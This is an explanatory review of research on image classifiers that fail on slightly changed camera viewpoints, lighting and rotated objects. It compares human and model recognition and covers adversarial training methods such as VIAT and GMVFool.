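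The update changes the distribution's shape as well as its centre. Suppose the three best candidates raised the camera by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03 units and brought it closer to the object by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04. In a simplified version of the update, the centre moves up by 0.03 and closer by 0.04, and the distribution stretches along that diagonal, so most of the next candidates both raise the camera and bring it closer. The covariance matrix stores which parameters to change together.

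The researchers chose this optimiser because gradient descent through a differentiable renderer struggled to find errors, as it had for Alcorn and colleagues. They attribute this difficulty to the small number of adjustable settings. In earlier work on simple artificial data, a gradient-based search found failures only above about 60 dimensions, whereas CMA-Search works with as few as three.

Unlike ViewFool, CMA-Search stops at the first failure, so some of the images it returns may be isolated points.

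### How often the search succeeded

The main measure is the attack rate, the share of correctly classified starting images for which the search finds a failure inside the ranges. It was 71% for ResNet18, a small convolutional network, with an average change in camera position of only 1.83%. For a vision transformer (ViT), it was 85%, with an average change of 1.34%. If these percentages are relative to the camera's distance from the object, a sideways move of 1.83% turns the view by about one degree. The search could also change the other camera parameters. The first version of the paper gives limits of 3.6% for ResNet18's camera position and 11.6% for the point the camera looks at.

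The table compares six networks. The lighting column comes from the paper's first version, in which the search kept the camera still and changed only the lights.

| Network | Accuracy on new images of the training objects | Camera search succeeded | Lighting search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 33% |
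| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 52% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 41% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 54% |

Later versions of the paper raise ResNet18's lighting figure to 42%, with an average lighting change of 6.52%. The journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), gives the same 71% and 42%.

Each rate comes from 20 starting images and ten repeats. If every repeat used new images, that is 200 starts per network, and chance could move a rate by about six points either way. The difference between the first two networks, 45% and 53%, may therefore be due to chance, but both differ from the transformers by far too much for chance to explain.

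The first two networks are designed so that shifting an object within the picture barely affects their output. When the search could only shift the picture, it found no error from almost 95% of its starting points. The design gave much less protection against camera movement, which changes more than the object's position in the picture.

The networks did only slightly worse on 3D models that were not in the training set. ResNet18 fell from 75% to 70%, and ViT scored 59% compared with 58%. So they had learned something general about the categories, and memorising the training objects does not explain the failures.

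The group also checked whether the failures clustered in one part of the range. They plotted the camera positions, aiming points, up directions and lens widths of the failing images, and found failures throughout the range. Networks trained on ordinary photographs have weak spots, such as trucks tipped onto their noses, but these plots showed no similar weak spot. However, plotting each setting separately can hide a bad combination. A distant camera with a wide lens makes the object tiny, and such images could fail often without standing out clearly in any one plot.

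### The explanation from class boundaries

Madan and colleagues attribute the failures to the geometry of the data. According to the theory they favour, when data have many dimensions, most points lie close to a true class boundary, where the correct label changes from one class to another. A network never learns this boundary exactly, and even a small misplacement leaves errors next to most points.

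Suppose a class fills a cube exactly, and its points are spread evenly through it. In 20 dimensions, a third of the points lie within 1% of the cube's width from some face. In 100 dimensions, 87% do, and in 500 nearly all do, because each extra dimension adds two more faces that a point can be near.

The group weighed this against a second explanation, that the network's learned function is too jagged and produces narrow spikes of wrong answers everywhere, including far from any boundary. Training methods that make the function smoother would remove spikes but would not help a network whose boundary is slightly misplaced.

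To tell the two explanations apart, the group ran an experiment on artificial data with two classes of points, each spread evenly over its own region, in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The task is easy enough for a decision tree, a much simpler kind of program than a neural network. The neural networks they attacked were over 99% accurate, except in two cases where the training set was too small. CMA-Search ran for up to 1,500 rounds, and its attack rate was close to 100% until the training set became very large. When the group mapped the area around the failures, the errors formed one continuous strip next to the edge of the class, with no spikes elsewhere. This is good evidence for the boundary explanation on this dataset.

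More data eventually fixed the problem, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions multiplied the amount needed by almost 100. With 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points were not enough. If every fivefold increase in dimensions required 100 times more data, 500 dimensions would need about a billion points, but two measurements are too few to establish such a rule.

The group also added 20,000 of the failures to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions and retrained the network. The attack rate stayed at 100%. They explain that the failures come from the same distribution as the rest of the training set, so adding them is much like adding ordinary points. One of their networks became robust with 100,000 points in 20 dimensions. If 20 dimensions require roughly that many, 100 dimensions would need about 10 million, and the enlarged training set of 120,000 is about 1% of that.

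One further result does not fit the boundary explanation so neatly. Starting from that robust 20-dimensional network, the group changed one source of randomness at a time:

| What changed | Average attack rate |
|---|---|
| The search's own random draws | 14% |
| The order of training steps | 22% |
| The training points | 8% |
| The network's initial weights | 99% |

With different initial weights but the same data, the robustness disappeared. The true boundary did not change, so closeness to it cannot be the whole cause of the failures. The accuracy of the learned boundary depends partly on the initial weights, and the theory does not explain why some initial weights are so much better than others.

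The theory is harder to apply to the rendered objects. In the artificial data, a point that moves far enough reaches the other class, but moving the camera never turns a sofa into a bus, so the ten camera parameters contain no true class boundary. The theory could still hold for the images, because some views of different objects look almost alike, and a small camera movement might bring a render close to one of those views. Supporting this would require showing that the failing renders resemble the class they were mistaken for. The attack rates and the spread of failures do not show this, so the evidence for the boundary explanation is much stronger for the artificial data than for the renders.

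### How much ordinary errors explain

The classifiers of rendered objects were 58% to 82% accurate before any search, and ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of new images. If a quarter of the images near a correctly classified one also failed, independently of each other, then five tries would find a failure 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), which is more than CMA-Search's measured success rate of 71%. The same arithmetic gives 63% for the Anti-Aliased Network and 93% for ViT, compared with measured rates of 45% and 85%. CMA-Search also makes many more than five tries. When searching over ten numbers, its software library draws ten candidates per round by default, which would allow 150 renders. With 150 independent tries, a failure rate of just 1% among nearby images would produce a success rate of 78%.

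Nearby images are not independent, though. Two renders a degree apart look almost the same, so a network usually gives them the same label, and the failure rate close to a correctly classified image should be well below a quarter. The arithmetic only shows that a 71% success rate is unremarkable for a classifier this inaccurate. It also fits the table above, where the less accurate networks were generally easier to fool. It does not explain why such small movements were enough to change the label.

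Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, addressed the same question for changes to pixels. They added random noise to an image, with standard deviation σ for each value, and measured the share μ of noisy copies that a network got wrong. If the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, the distance d from the original image to the nearest error is

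$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with noise of σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. A typical noisy copy is farther away, at σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the typical copy is at 5.54, 24 times as far as the nearest error. With only three values per image, it would be at 0.17, closer than the nearest error.

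Ford and colleagues then measured both quantities for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The nearest errors a search could find were at roughly the distances the formula predicts. They conclude that errors so close to clean images are unsurprising, given how often these networks fail on noisy images. They also cite a theorem that, for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy copy as far as possible from an error. If the errors are in scattered pockets instead, the typical noisy copy is at least as close to one.

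This argument explains the artificial data well. In 500 dimensions a typical random move has length 22.4σ, so an error rate of 1% would put the nearest failure at about a tenth of that distance. The match is loose because the artificial points were spread evenly rather than normally distributed, but the argument may still explain how a network can be over 99% accurate and fail next to nearly every point.

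High dimension has much less effect with only ten camera parameters. A typical random move has length 3.16σ, and an error rate of 1% would put the nearest failure at 2.33σ, about three quarters of that distance. Only a high error rate would bring it much closer. If a quarter of random moves caused an error, the nearest failure would be at about a fifth of the typical distance.

The movements that fooled ResNet18 seem smaller than even this predicts. If all its errors, a quarter of all images, lay on one side of a flat boundary through the space of the ten camera parameters, even the 71% of correct images nearest the boundary would have to change each parameter by roughly 7% of its range, on average, to reach it. The measured change in camera position was 1.83%. The comparison is imprecise, because the camera's aim sometimes changed by more and the percentages may not be shares of the full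 range. But it suggests that the failures occupy many small pockets among the correct images, which fits the plots showing failures everywhere. Ordinary error rates explain why there is a failure somewhere nearby, but not why right and wrong answers are so finely mixed.

### What happens with far more data

If inaccuracy is the main cause of failures, a classifier with nearly perfect accuracy should have few of them inside its training distribution. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on a task for which they could generate unlimited labelled images. Each image shows a curve, and the network has to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from 1,200 numbers and computes the correct label geometrically, so the researchers could change the numbers slightly and recompute the label.

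They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. Training on about 33,000 images gave only 89.35%, so the task is not trivial. They then used the network's gradients to search for failures by changing the 1,200 numbers, which keeps every image within what the program can draw. They tried nine sizes of change, from tiny to large, and the most damaging lowered accuracy to 94.8%. Larger changes did less harm because they often made the curve easier to read.

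The search therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. A search that could alter the pixels freely reduced accuracy to 12.86% with changes that are very hard to see, so the network was still fragile outside its training distribution.

The researchers also estimated how close an image was to the true boundary by finding the smallest change to the 1,200 numbers that altered the correct label. The smallest change they tried was enough to reach the boundary for about 6% of ordinary images, compared with 53% of the images the network got wrong. The failures from the restricted search were farther from the boundary than the network's ordinary mistakes but closer than typical images, and many of these failures look ambiguous to a person. The results support one part of Madan and colleagues' explanation, that errors gather near the true boundary. The other part, that most images are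 near a boundary, does not seem to hold for these curves, at least at the smallest distance.

The number of dimensions also cannot determine how much data a network needs. In the experiment by Madan and colleagues, 10 million points were not enough for 500 dimensions, but 66 million images were enough for 1,200 here. Many changes to the 1,200 numbers probably make little difference to the curve, so far fewer dimensions may matter for the task.

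Curves with two labels are much simpler than lit objects in 11 categories, so the result does not transfer directly. The same test on rendered objects would settle the matter. It would involve training on tens of millions of renders until accuracy approaches 99%, then running CMA-Search again. If a one-degree turn still fooled the network from most starting images, its ordinary errors could not be the reason.

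### Photographs from ImageNet

Madan and colleagues also tried the search on ImageNet photographs, where no 3D model is available. They used a network that takes one photograph and generates the view from a slightly different camera position. The network can shift the camera along three axes but cannot rotate it or change the lens or lighting. CMA-Search found small shifts that made ResNet18 and OpenAI's CLIP misclassify the generated images.

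This extension loses the main advantage of the rendered data. The group acknowledges that it cannot be sure the generated images belong to the training distribution. This is even harder to determine for CLIP, because its training images were not sampled from preset ranges.

The generator may also cause errors. It sometimes produced blurry pictures, which the group excluded, but less visible flaws could also mislead a classifier, as with AdvDreamer's reconstructed objects. Generating views with random shifts of the same size and counting how many the classifier gets wrong would be a useful check. The journal version adds Co3D, a collection of videos filmed around everyday objects, and reports that the findings extend to it. Real frames from neighbouring camera positions would be a better test than generated ones because they contain no generation flaws, although nobody can list every view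 that a network trained on photographs has seen.

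## People and networks compared on objects in unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues did not test people on their renders, and only seven people took the preliminary test on ObjectNet's photographs. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Netta Ollikka and four colleagues gave people and networks the same pictures and questions. The team included Abbas and Deny, who had already tested networks on rotated objects.

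### Fifty-one objects and a choice of two labels

Ollikka and colleagues picked 51 ImageNet classes and found a 3D model for each on Sketchfab, an online library. Objects had to look different from different sides and have an obvious upright position, which excluded balls and pens. The researchers also required that EfficientNet-L2, the Noisy Student network that did best in Abbas and Deny's tests, recognise each object when it was upright.

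The team rendered each object without a background at 180 random orientations and ran EfficientNet on every picture. For each object, they kept one orientation that EfficientNet got right and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six objects, so the final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated pictures that it got right and 45 rotated pictures that it got wrong.

Each picture came with two labels, one correct and one wrong. If EfficientNet had misclassified the picture, the wrong label was its answer, such as "whistle" for an acoustic guitar. If it had been correct, the wrong label was usually its second choice. Random guessing would be right half the time, so these scores look much higher than accuracies from tests with 1,000 possible answers.

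The 24 observers were Finnish students aged 19 to 54. Twelve saw each picture for 40 milliseconds (ms) and twelve for 150 ms. Coloured squares then flickered for half a second to cut short the brain's processing of the picture, and the two labels appeared after that. Each observer saw 49 pictures and never the same object in two poses, because recognising an object once makes it easier to recognise again. The observers then saw their pictures a second time, with no time limit, no flicker and the labels on the screen from the start. They took 2 seconds on average to answer in this second viewing.

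The researchers ran the same test on five image networks: SWAG, BEiT, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT. The team counted whichever of the two labels a network scored higher as its answer, ignoring the other 998 classes.

### Accuracy and viewing time

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
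| Five networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The five networks made one mistake in total on the upright pictures. On the rotated pictures, their accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points, while the accuracy of people with unlimited time did not fall. SWAG was the most accurate network on the rotated pictures, at 70.1%.

The two-label format makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a viewer recognises a share r of the pictures and guesses evenly on the rest, accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2, so r = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this formula, the networks recognised about 34% of the rotated objects, people at 40 ms about 40%, people at 150 ms about 77% and people with unlimited time about 98%. These figures are rough because the wrong labels were tempting, so guesses would not have been split evenly.

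The five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% when the team turned the objects by only 10° either way from upright, so the use of computer graphics does not explain the networks' failures on unusual poses.

With unlimited time, people made so few errors (about four in 384 answers on rotated objects) that the team attributes them to wrong key presses and misread labels, which some observers reported. Viewing time may not fully explain the difference between the 150 ms and unlimited results, though, because the paper's statistics imply that the same twelve people did both rounds, starting with 150 ms. In the untimed round, they had already seen each picture and its labels, and they could look back and forth between the two. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse made a negligible difference because the untimed task was so easy, but they did not test this. The increase from 69.8%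 to 88.4% is better evidence that time matters, since the two groups differed only in how long they saw the pictures.

In an earlier comparison, from 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks were closing the gap with people on many kinds of distorted image. Their distortions, such as blur and changed colours, mostly altered local texture, and they gave people 200 ms per image. Such a time limit can make people look weaker than they are, since people at 150 ms were still about 10 points below their best on rotated objects.

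### Pictures chosen because a network failed on them

Nearly half the rotated pictures were included because EfficientNet got them wrong, which could bias the test against networks. The five networks, none of which is EfficientNet, scored 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the ones EfficientNet got right. The 67.1% in the table is the unweighted average of the two.

That average gives the difficult poses too much weight. Ollikka and colleagues say that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses, but this is only roughly a failure rate, because Abbas and Deny, whom they cite, report it as the drop in accuracy from upright to other poses. If about one pose in seven is difficult, the five networks would average around 76% on random poses, still more than 20 points below people with unlimited time.

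Choosing pictures that EfficientNet got right favours the networks, if anything, so the results on these pictures are a good answer to the objection. People scored nearly 100% on them, and the best of the five networks scored 82%.

The wrong labels for every picture came from EfficientNet, and a label that a network is likely to choose can be absurd to a person. For the upright bow tie, the alternative was "Windsor tie", a hard choice for anyone who doesn't wear ties. For the two rotated bow ties, the alternatives were "Band Aid" and "hammerhead shark". A person who cannot quite make out the object could still rule out a shark. This might be why people scored slightly higher on rotated objects than on upright ones, and it means they would probably score below 98.9% if they had to name the objects unprompted. However, the labels alone do not give the answers away, or people would have done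 better at 40 ms.

### Do hurried people make the networks' mistakes?

At 40 ms, people were about as accurate as the networks. Some neuroscientists use such networks as models of the brain's first rapid pass over an image, so it matters whether people and networks also fail on the same pictures.

Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will often agree by luck. Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, removes the luck:

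$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which viewers i and j were both right or both wrong, and p_i and p_j are their accuracies. If both viewers are 70% accurate, they would both be right by chance on 49% of pictures and both wrong on 9%, so c_exp is 0.58. If they actually match on 79% of pictures, κ is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they are always right and wrong on the same pictures.

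No observer saw every picture, so the team combined the twelve people tested at 40 ms into four groups of three, with each group covering all the rotated pictures once. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Whether someone recognizes an object shown for 40 ms depends partly on attention and where they are looking, so even two people who see in exactly the same way would not agree very closely. Ollikka and colleagues report that people's errors were generally less predictable than the networks'. The significance test also treats 30 pairs of viewers as independent, although each network appears in several of them.

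The two halves of the rotated set provide firmer evidence. The networks did 26 points worse on the pictures EfficientNet had misclassified, but people did about equally well on both halves, with or without a time limit. Random lapses cannot produce that result, because they average out. The twelve people at 40 ms gave about 200 answers on each half, enough that a 26-point gap would have been clear. EfficientNet's weaknesses therefore seem to be common among networks and rare among people, even under a time limit.

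The team's explanation is that people rely on an object's overall structure and networks on its details. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it at 40 ms. Most people failed to recognise a jellyfish that all the networks got right. Its outline and colour would also suit a lampshade, but the pattern on its body identifies it to anyone with time to see it. The explanation fits earlier research, but here it is based on only a handful of pictures. The team notes that a proper test would have to change objects' surface texture and shape independently.

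### Why people need longer

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed that the further one drawing of a solid shape is turned from another, the longer people need to judge whether both show the same shape, as if they were rotating it in their heads. Ollikka and colleagues consider a 1985 study by Pierre Jolicoeur the closest to their own. Jolicoeur found that the time people took to name sketches of everyday objects grew in proportion to how far the sketches were turned from upright.

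Jolicoeur's result is relevant to an old disagreement about how people recognise objects. In 1987, Irving Biederman proposed that the brain breaks an object into simple solids, such as cylinders, bricks and cones, which he called geons. A few dozen geons are enough because they can be joined in many ways. For example, a mug is a cylinder with a curved handle on its side, and a pail is a cylinder with the handle on top. A cylinder's edges identify it from almost any direction, so under this theory the viewpoint should hardly matter as long as the parts are visible.

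In rival accounts, the brain stores particular views of an object and compares new images with them. Recognition should then become slower or less reliable the further a view is from a familiar one. The steady increase in naming time that Jolicoeur found fits this prediction better than it fits Biederman's theory.

The pictures that people missed at 40 ms give some support to each theory. Many showed a long object, such as a corkscrew or a violin, end-on, and others hid the most informative part, such as the face of a watch. Both theories predict trouble with these. But people also struggled with a jellyfish and a parachute that were rotated only within the plane of the picture, which kept every part in view. Biederman's theory can partly explain this because it also uses the relations between parts, and a relation such as "on top of" no longer holds when an object is upside down.

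The experiment could not settle the question because the team did not measure how accuracy changes with angle. This is hard to do with real objects. Someone shown a violin at ten angles would learn what it is, and if the team used ten different objects, the same rotation would make some harder to recognize than others. The team suggests using artificial objects instead.

They list several processes in the brain that might take up the extra time:

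- **Gathering evidence.** Coarse and fine details of a picture reach the visual areas at different times, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look gives a fuller and more reliable picture.
- **Loops within the visual system.** For roughly the first 80 ms, signals mostly travel one way, from the eye through successive visual areas. After that, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and earlier research suggests that a flickering mask disrupts this.
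- **Loops with other parts of the brain.** Frontal areas direct attention and eye movements, and areas involved in memory may combine several glances into one object.

The last of these starts about 150 ms after the first glance at the earliest, so it cannot explain the improvement between 40 and 150 ms, though it may well contribute to later gains. The experiment does not separate the other two, because the mask interrupts both and looping signals may be how the brain gathers evidence.

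The five image networks are feed-forward, meaning the signal passes through the layers once, so they take exactly as long to process a stretcher seen from below as an upright one. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks with loops might cope better with unusual poses, but know of nobody who has tried them for this purpose.

### Seven vision-language models

The team also tested seven vision-language models. Six are chat models, and the team asked them what was in the picture, giving the two labels as options A and B. The seventh, SigLIP, works like CLIP and only scores how well each label matches the picture.

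| Model | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. The two Gemini models were about as accurate as people with unlimited time, since the difference between 97.7% and 98.9% is roughly one picture. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 96 pictures. The scoring may have lowered some models' results, because any answer other than the two labels counted as wrong. The team left out a few pictures for which Gemini's safety filter blocked an answer.

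Most of these models shared EfficientNet's weaknesses to some degree. Based on the published gaps between the two halves of the rotated set, GPT-4o scored about 94% on the pictures EfficientNet got right and 76% on the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 78% and 47%, much like the image networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell only from 100% to about 95%.

Swapping options A and B made no difference. On the pictures that EfficientNet got wrong, rewording the question raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 78% and lowered Gemini's from 95% to 91%. Each change amounts to one or two pictures.

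It is unknown why Gemini did so well. As a chat model, it may be able to reason back from the labels. A person puzzled by a shape can read "stretcher" and "matchstick", look again, and ask which would look like that, and a model that reads the question along with the picture may be able to do the same. The image networks cannot, because their scores for all 1,000 classes are the same whichever two labels the team offers. But SigLIP cannot deliberate either, and it scored about the same as GPT-4o and well above all five image networks. A model can therefore score in the 80s without reasoning from the labels, although such reasoning might still account for Gemini's last dozen points.

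Gemini's training data may also have included more pictures overall, or more pictures of tilted objects. Another possibility is contamination: the 3D models were freely available online, so pictures of them may have been in the training data. Google has published too little about that data for outsiders to check. Repeating the test with 3D models that have never been online would show whether contamination explains the result.

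*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) evaluated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 visual tests that psychologists had designed for patients or experiments. The models did well at recognising an object across different 3D views, but far worse than healthy adults on apparently simpler tasks, such as comparing the orientation of lines. Depending on the model, scores on 16 to 18 of the tests were low enough for a clinician to suspect an impairment in a patient.

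Claude's 62.5% on rotated objects is hard to reconcile with that good result on 3D views. The group averaged its results over the three models, which could hide a weakness in one of them. The group's views also came from standard test batteries, not from a search for a network's mistakes, so they may have been easier.

### Rotation tests on newer models

No retest of the 147 pictures on models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. Several groups have tested newer models on rotation, but they mostly asked the models about the rotation rather than what the object was.

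Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, rotated photographs by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models to identify the angle. On a set of 50 photographs, people were right at least 97% of the time at every angle. GPT-5 was right on every upright photograph and 81% of the upside-down ones, but on only 41% at 90° and 59% at 270°. These last two figures add up to 100%, as expected if the model always detects that a photograph is on its side but guesses which way. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50% at 90° and 40% at 270°. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

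A model that cannot tell which way a photograph is turned might still name everything in it. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models whether rotating one picture would give another. GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the true pairs when the pictures were photographs, 85% when they were sketches and 70% when they were handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 85%, 73% and 55%. Both models almost never accepted a false pair of photographs or sketches. The group concludes that models match the pictures by recognising what they show and are much weaker when they must rely on geometry alone. If so, newer models can probably identify the object in a turned photograph, at least when the object is familiar and rich in detail. The results are only weak evidence about solid objects turned to show new surfaces,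 which were the hardest case for the best networks in the tests by Abbas and Deny.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on 68 pictures whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. Qwen3.5-VL-9B interpreted 74% of the pictures correctly in their original orientation and 57% upside down. The upside-down picture shows something different, which may be harder to make out, so the drop is not evidence that rotation itself caused the errors.

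The group also used strings of characters that become other characters when turned upside down. Six of the nine models read both versions of the string correctly more than 90% of the time. When shown one version and asked what it would become, the best of the nine was right 6% of the time. These models therefore probably do not recognise turned pictures by anything like the mental rotation that Shepard and Metzler inferred in people.

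*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the newest test with solid objects, used photographs of products on a turntable. Given two views of a product, GPT-5.4 was 97.9% accurate at telling whether it had turned, but only 53.1% accurate at telling whether the turn was small, medium or large. People scored 88.9% on the second task, and guessing would give 33.3%. The products stayed upright, and the models did not have to name them.

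*4MT-VLM* (2026) covers two still newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, but uses whole scenes instead of single objects. The models had to recognise a scene from a different viewpoint, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini scored 39% when the wrong options closely resembled the right one and 85% when they differed more. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 31% and 55% on the same trials.

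## Training classifiers on the poses a search finds

If a network fails on overturned buses because its training photographs contain hardly any, adding pictures of some overturned buses should fix the failure on others too. If the network improves only on the buses in the training set, it has probably memorised them without learning what overturned buses have in common. Retraining is therefore both a possible fix and a test of whether missing data causes the failures.

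### One object per class

Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet's photographs together with renders of their 30 objects. For each object, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, used 1,300 for training and kept 50 for validation. They put the renders in 30 new classes, so a rendered school bus had a different label from ImageNet's photographs of school buses. In the tests, either label counted as correct.

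They then drew a million random poses for each of the 30 objects and for seven held-out objects, each from the same class as one of the 30. The table gives medians over objects. A confident error is a wrong answer with confidence above 0.7.

| | Original AlexNet | Retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors on held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Confident errors on training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
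| Confident errors on held-out objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The retrained network still classified 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, about the usual score for AlexNet, so the extra training did not noticeably reduce its accuracy on them.

Retraining almost eliminated errors on the training objects but left most of the errors on the new ones. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the network took two shortcuts. Every render had the same grey background, which could separate the 30 new classes from the 1,000 classes of photographs. Colour or texture could also be enough to tell only 30 objects apart, without their shape. A network that used the background to narrow its choice to the 30 new classes and then guessed at random would be right 3.3% of the time. The retrained network was right on 10.8% of the held-out poses, so a little of what it learned carried over to the new objects.

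The design also made it hard for the network to generalize, because a single training bus gave it no way to separate what all buses share from what is peculiar to that one. Overturned buses also had their own label, so the network never had to connect them with ImageNet's ordinary buses. The held-out figure is unreliable, because the median of seven objects is a single object's score. The original network, which had trained on neither set, made far fewer confident errors on the held-out objects than on the training objects, so the two sets were not equally difficult to begin with.

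The experiment shows that one object per class is too few, but it does not show how a network would do with a hundred per class. Alcorn and colleagues expected more objects to help but knew of no large public collection of 3D models of sufficient quality.

### Training against a moving target

The first large attempt came from several of the people behind ViewFool. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, propose a method they call VIAT, for viewpoint-invariant adversarial training. In adversarial training, a search looks for inputs that fool the network, the network trains on them, and the search starts again on the changed network. For N objects, VIAT's objective is

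$$\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p(v_i)} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\big[L(f_W(R(v_i)), y_i)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p(v_i)) \Big)$$

The part inside the large brackets is ViewFool's objective for object i, which rewards a wide region of viewpoints where the classifier does badly. The outer part adjusts the network's weights W to help the classifier do well even in those regions.

ViewFool was unsuitable for the inner search because its distribution has a single peak. A map of ResNet-50's loss as the camera turns shows several separate regions of high loss, and a network trained on only one of them may keep failing in the others. ViewFool was also too slow, taking about eight hours per object on the hardware the group used for this comparison.

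The replacement, GMVFool, learns a mixture of K normal distributions:

$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\,\mathcal{N}(u;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad v = a \tanh(u) + b$$

Each component k has its own centre, spread and weight ω_k, and the weights add up to 1. To draw a viewpoint, the program picks a component at random according to the weights and then samples from it. For example, suppose an angle can vary from 20° to 160°, and one component has weight 0.7 and its centre at u = 0.5, while another has weight 0.3 and its centre at u = −1. About seven draws in ten then fall around 122° and the rest around 37°. The search estimates its gradients from samples, as ViewFool does, and gives more weight to components whose views produce a high loss. Components that are not needed for an object shrink or come to overlap with others.

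The group used 15 components for training. With five components, GMVFool fooled ResNet-50 about as often as ViewFool did (91.56% against 91.50%), and its distribution was as spread out as ViewFool's would be with nearly five times the range in each of the six viewpoint numbers. It fooled Swin-B, a stronger network, slightly less often than ViewFool did (70.16% against 73.85%).

The same comparison includes a random-search baseline, which the ViewFool paper lacked. Random search fooled Swin-B 19.88% of the time, while viewpoints found against ResNet-50 fooled it 59.62% of the time in the earlier transfer test. The two tests used different objects, but the gap is large enough to suggest that views found by searching against one network are also hard for others.

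GMVFool takes about three minutes per object, roughly 160 times faster than ViewFool. Most of the speedup must come from Instant-NGP, a fast version of the neural radiance field, because GMVFool renders 100 samples at each of 50 steps, for a total of 5,000 renders, the same as ViewFool.

Training then goes as follows:

1. Fit a fast radiance field to pictures of each training object.
2. Run GMVFool for 50 steps on every object, against a network that has already learned from ordinary photographs.
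3. In each later round of training, pick one object per class at random and continue its search for ten steps against the network as it now stands.
4. Render each object from a viewpoint drawn from its own distribution half the time, and from the distribution of another object in its class the other half.
5. Mix the renders with ImageNet photographs, at one render to 32 photographs, and adjust the network to label both correctly.

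Sharing distributions within a class depends on its objects having similar bad viewpoints, and the group's loss maps for four sofas support this. Sharing also counteracts a problem late in training, when the distributions narrowed and the network started to overfit to a small set of views. Each class has nine training objects but gets only one update per round, so an object's distribution is on average several rounds out of date, and some variety from the other objects' distributions probably helps.

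### Results on new objects

The group built IM3D, a set of 3D models with ten objects in each of 100 ImageNet classes, nine for training and one for testing. The networks chose among only these 100 classes, which is easier than choosing among 1,000. The table compares VIAT with simpler ways of adding renders. The adversarial views are the ones GMVFool found.

| Renders added to training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
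|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Typical views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Found by ViewFool | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| Found by GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Accuracy on adversarial views rose by 51 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 54 for ViT-B/16, while accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by at most about a third of a point. With nine objects per class instead of one, the gains from training on unusual views carry over to new objects, at least when they are renders of the same kind.

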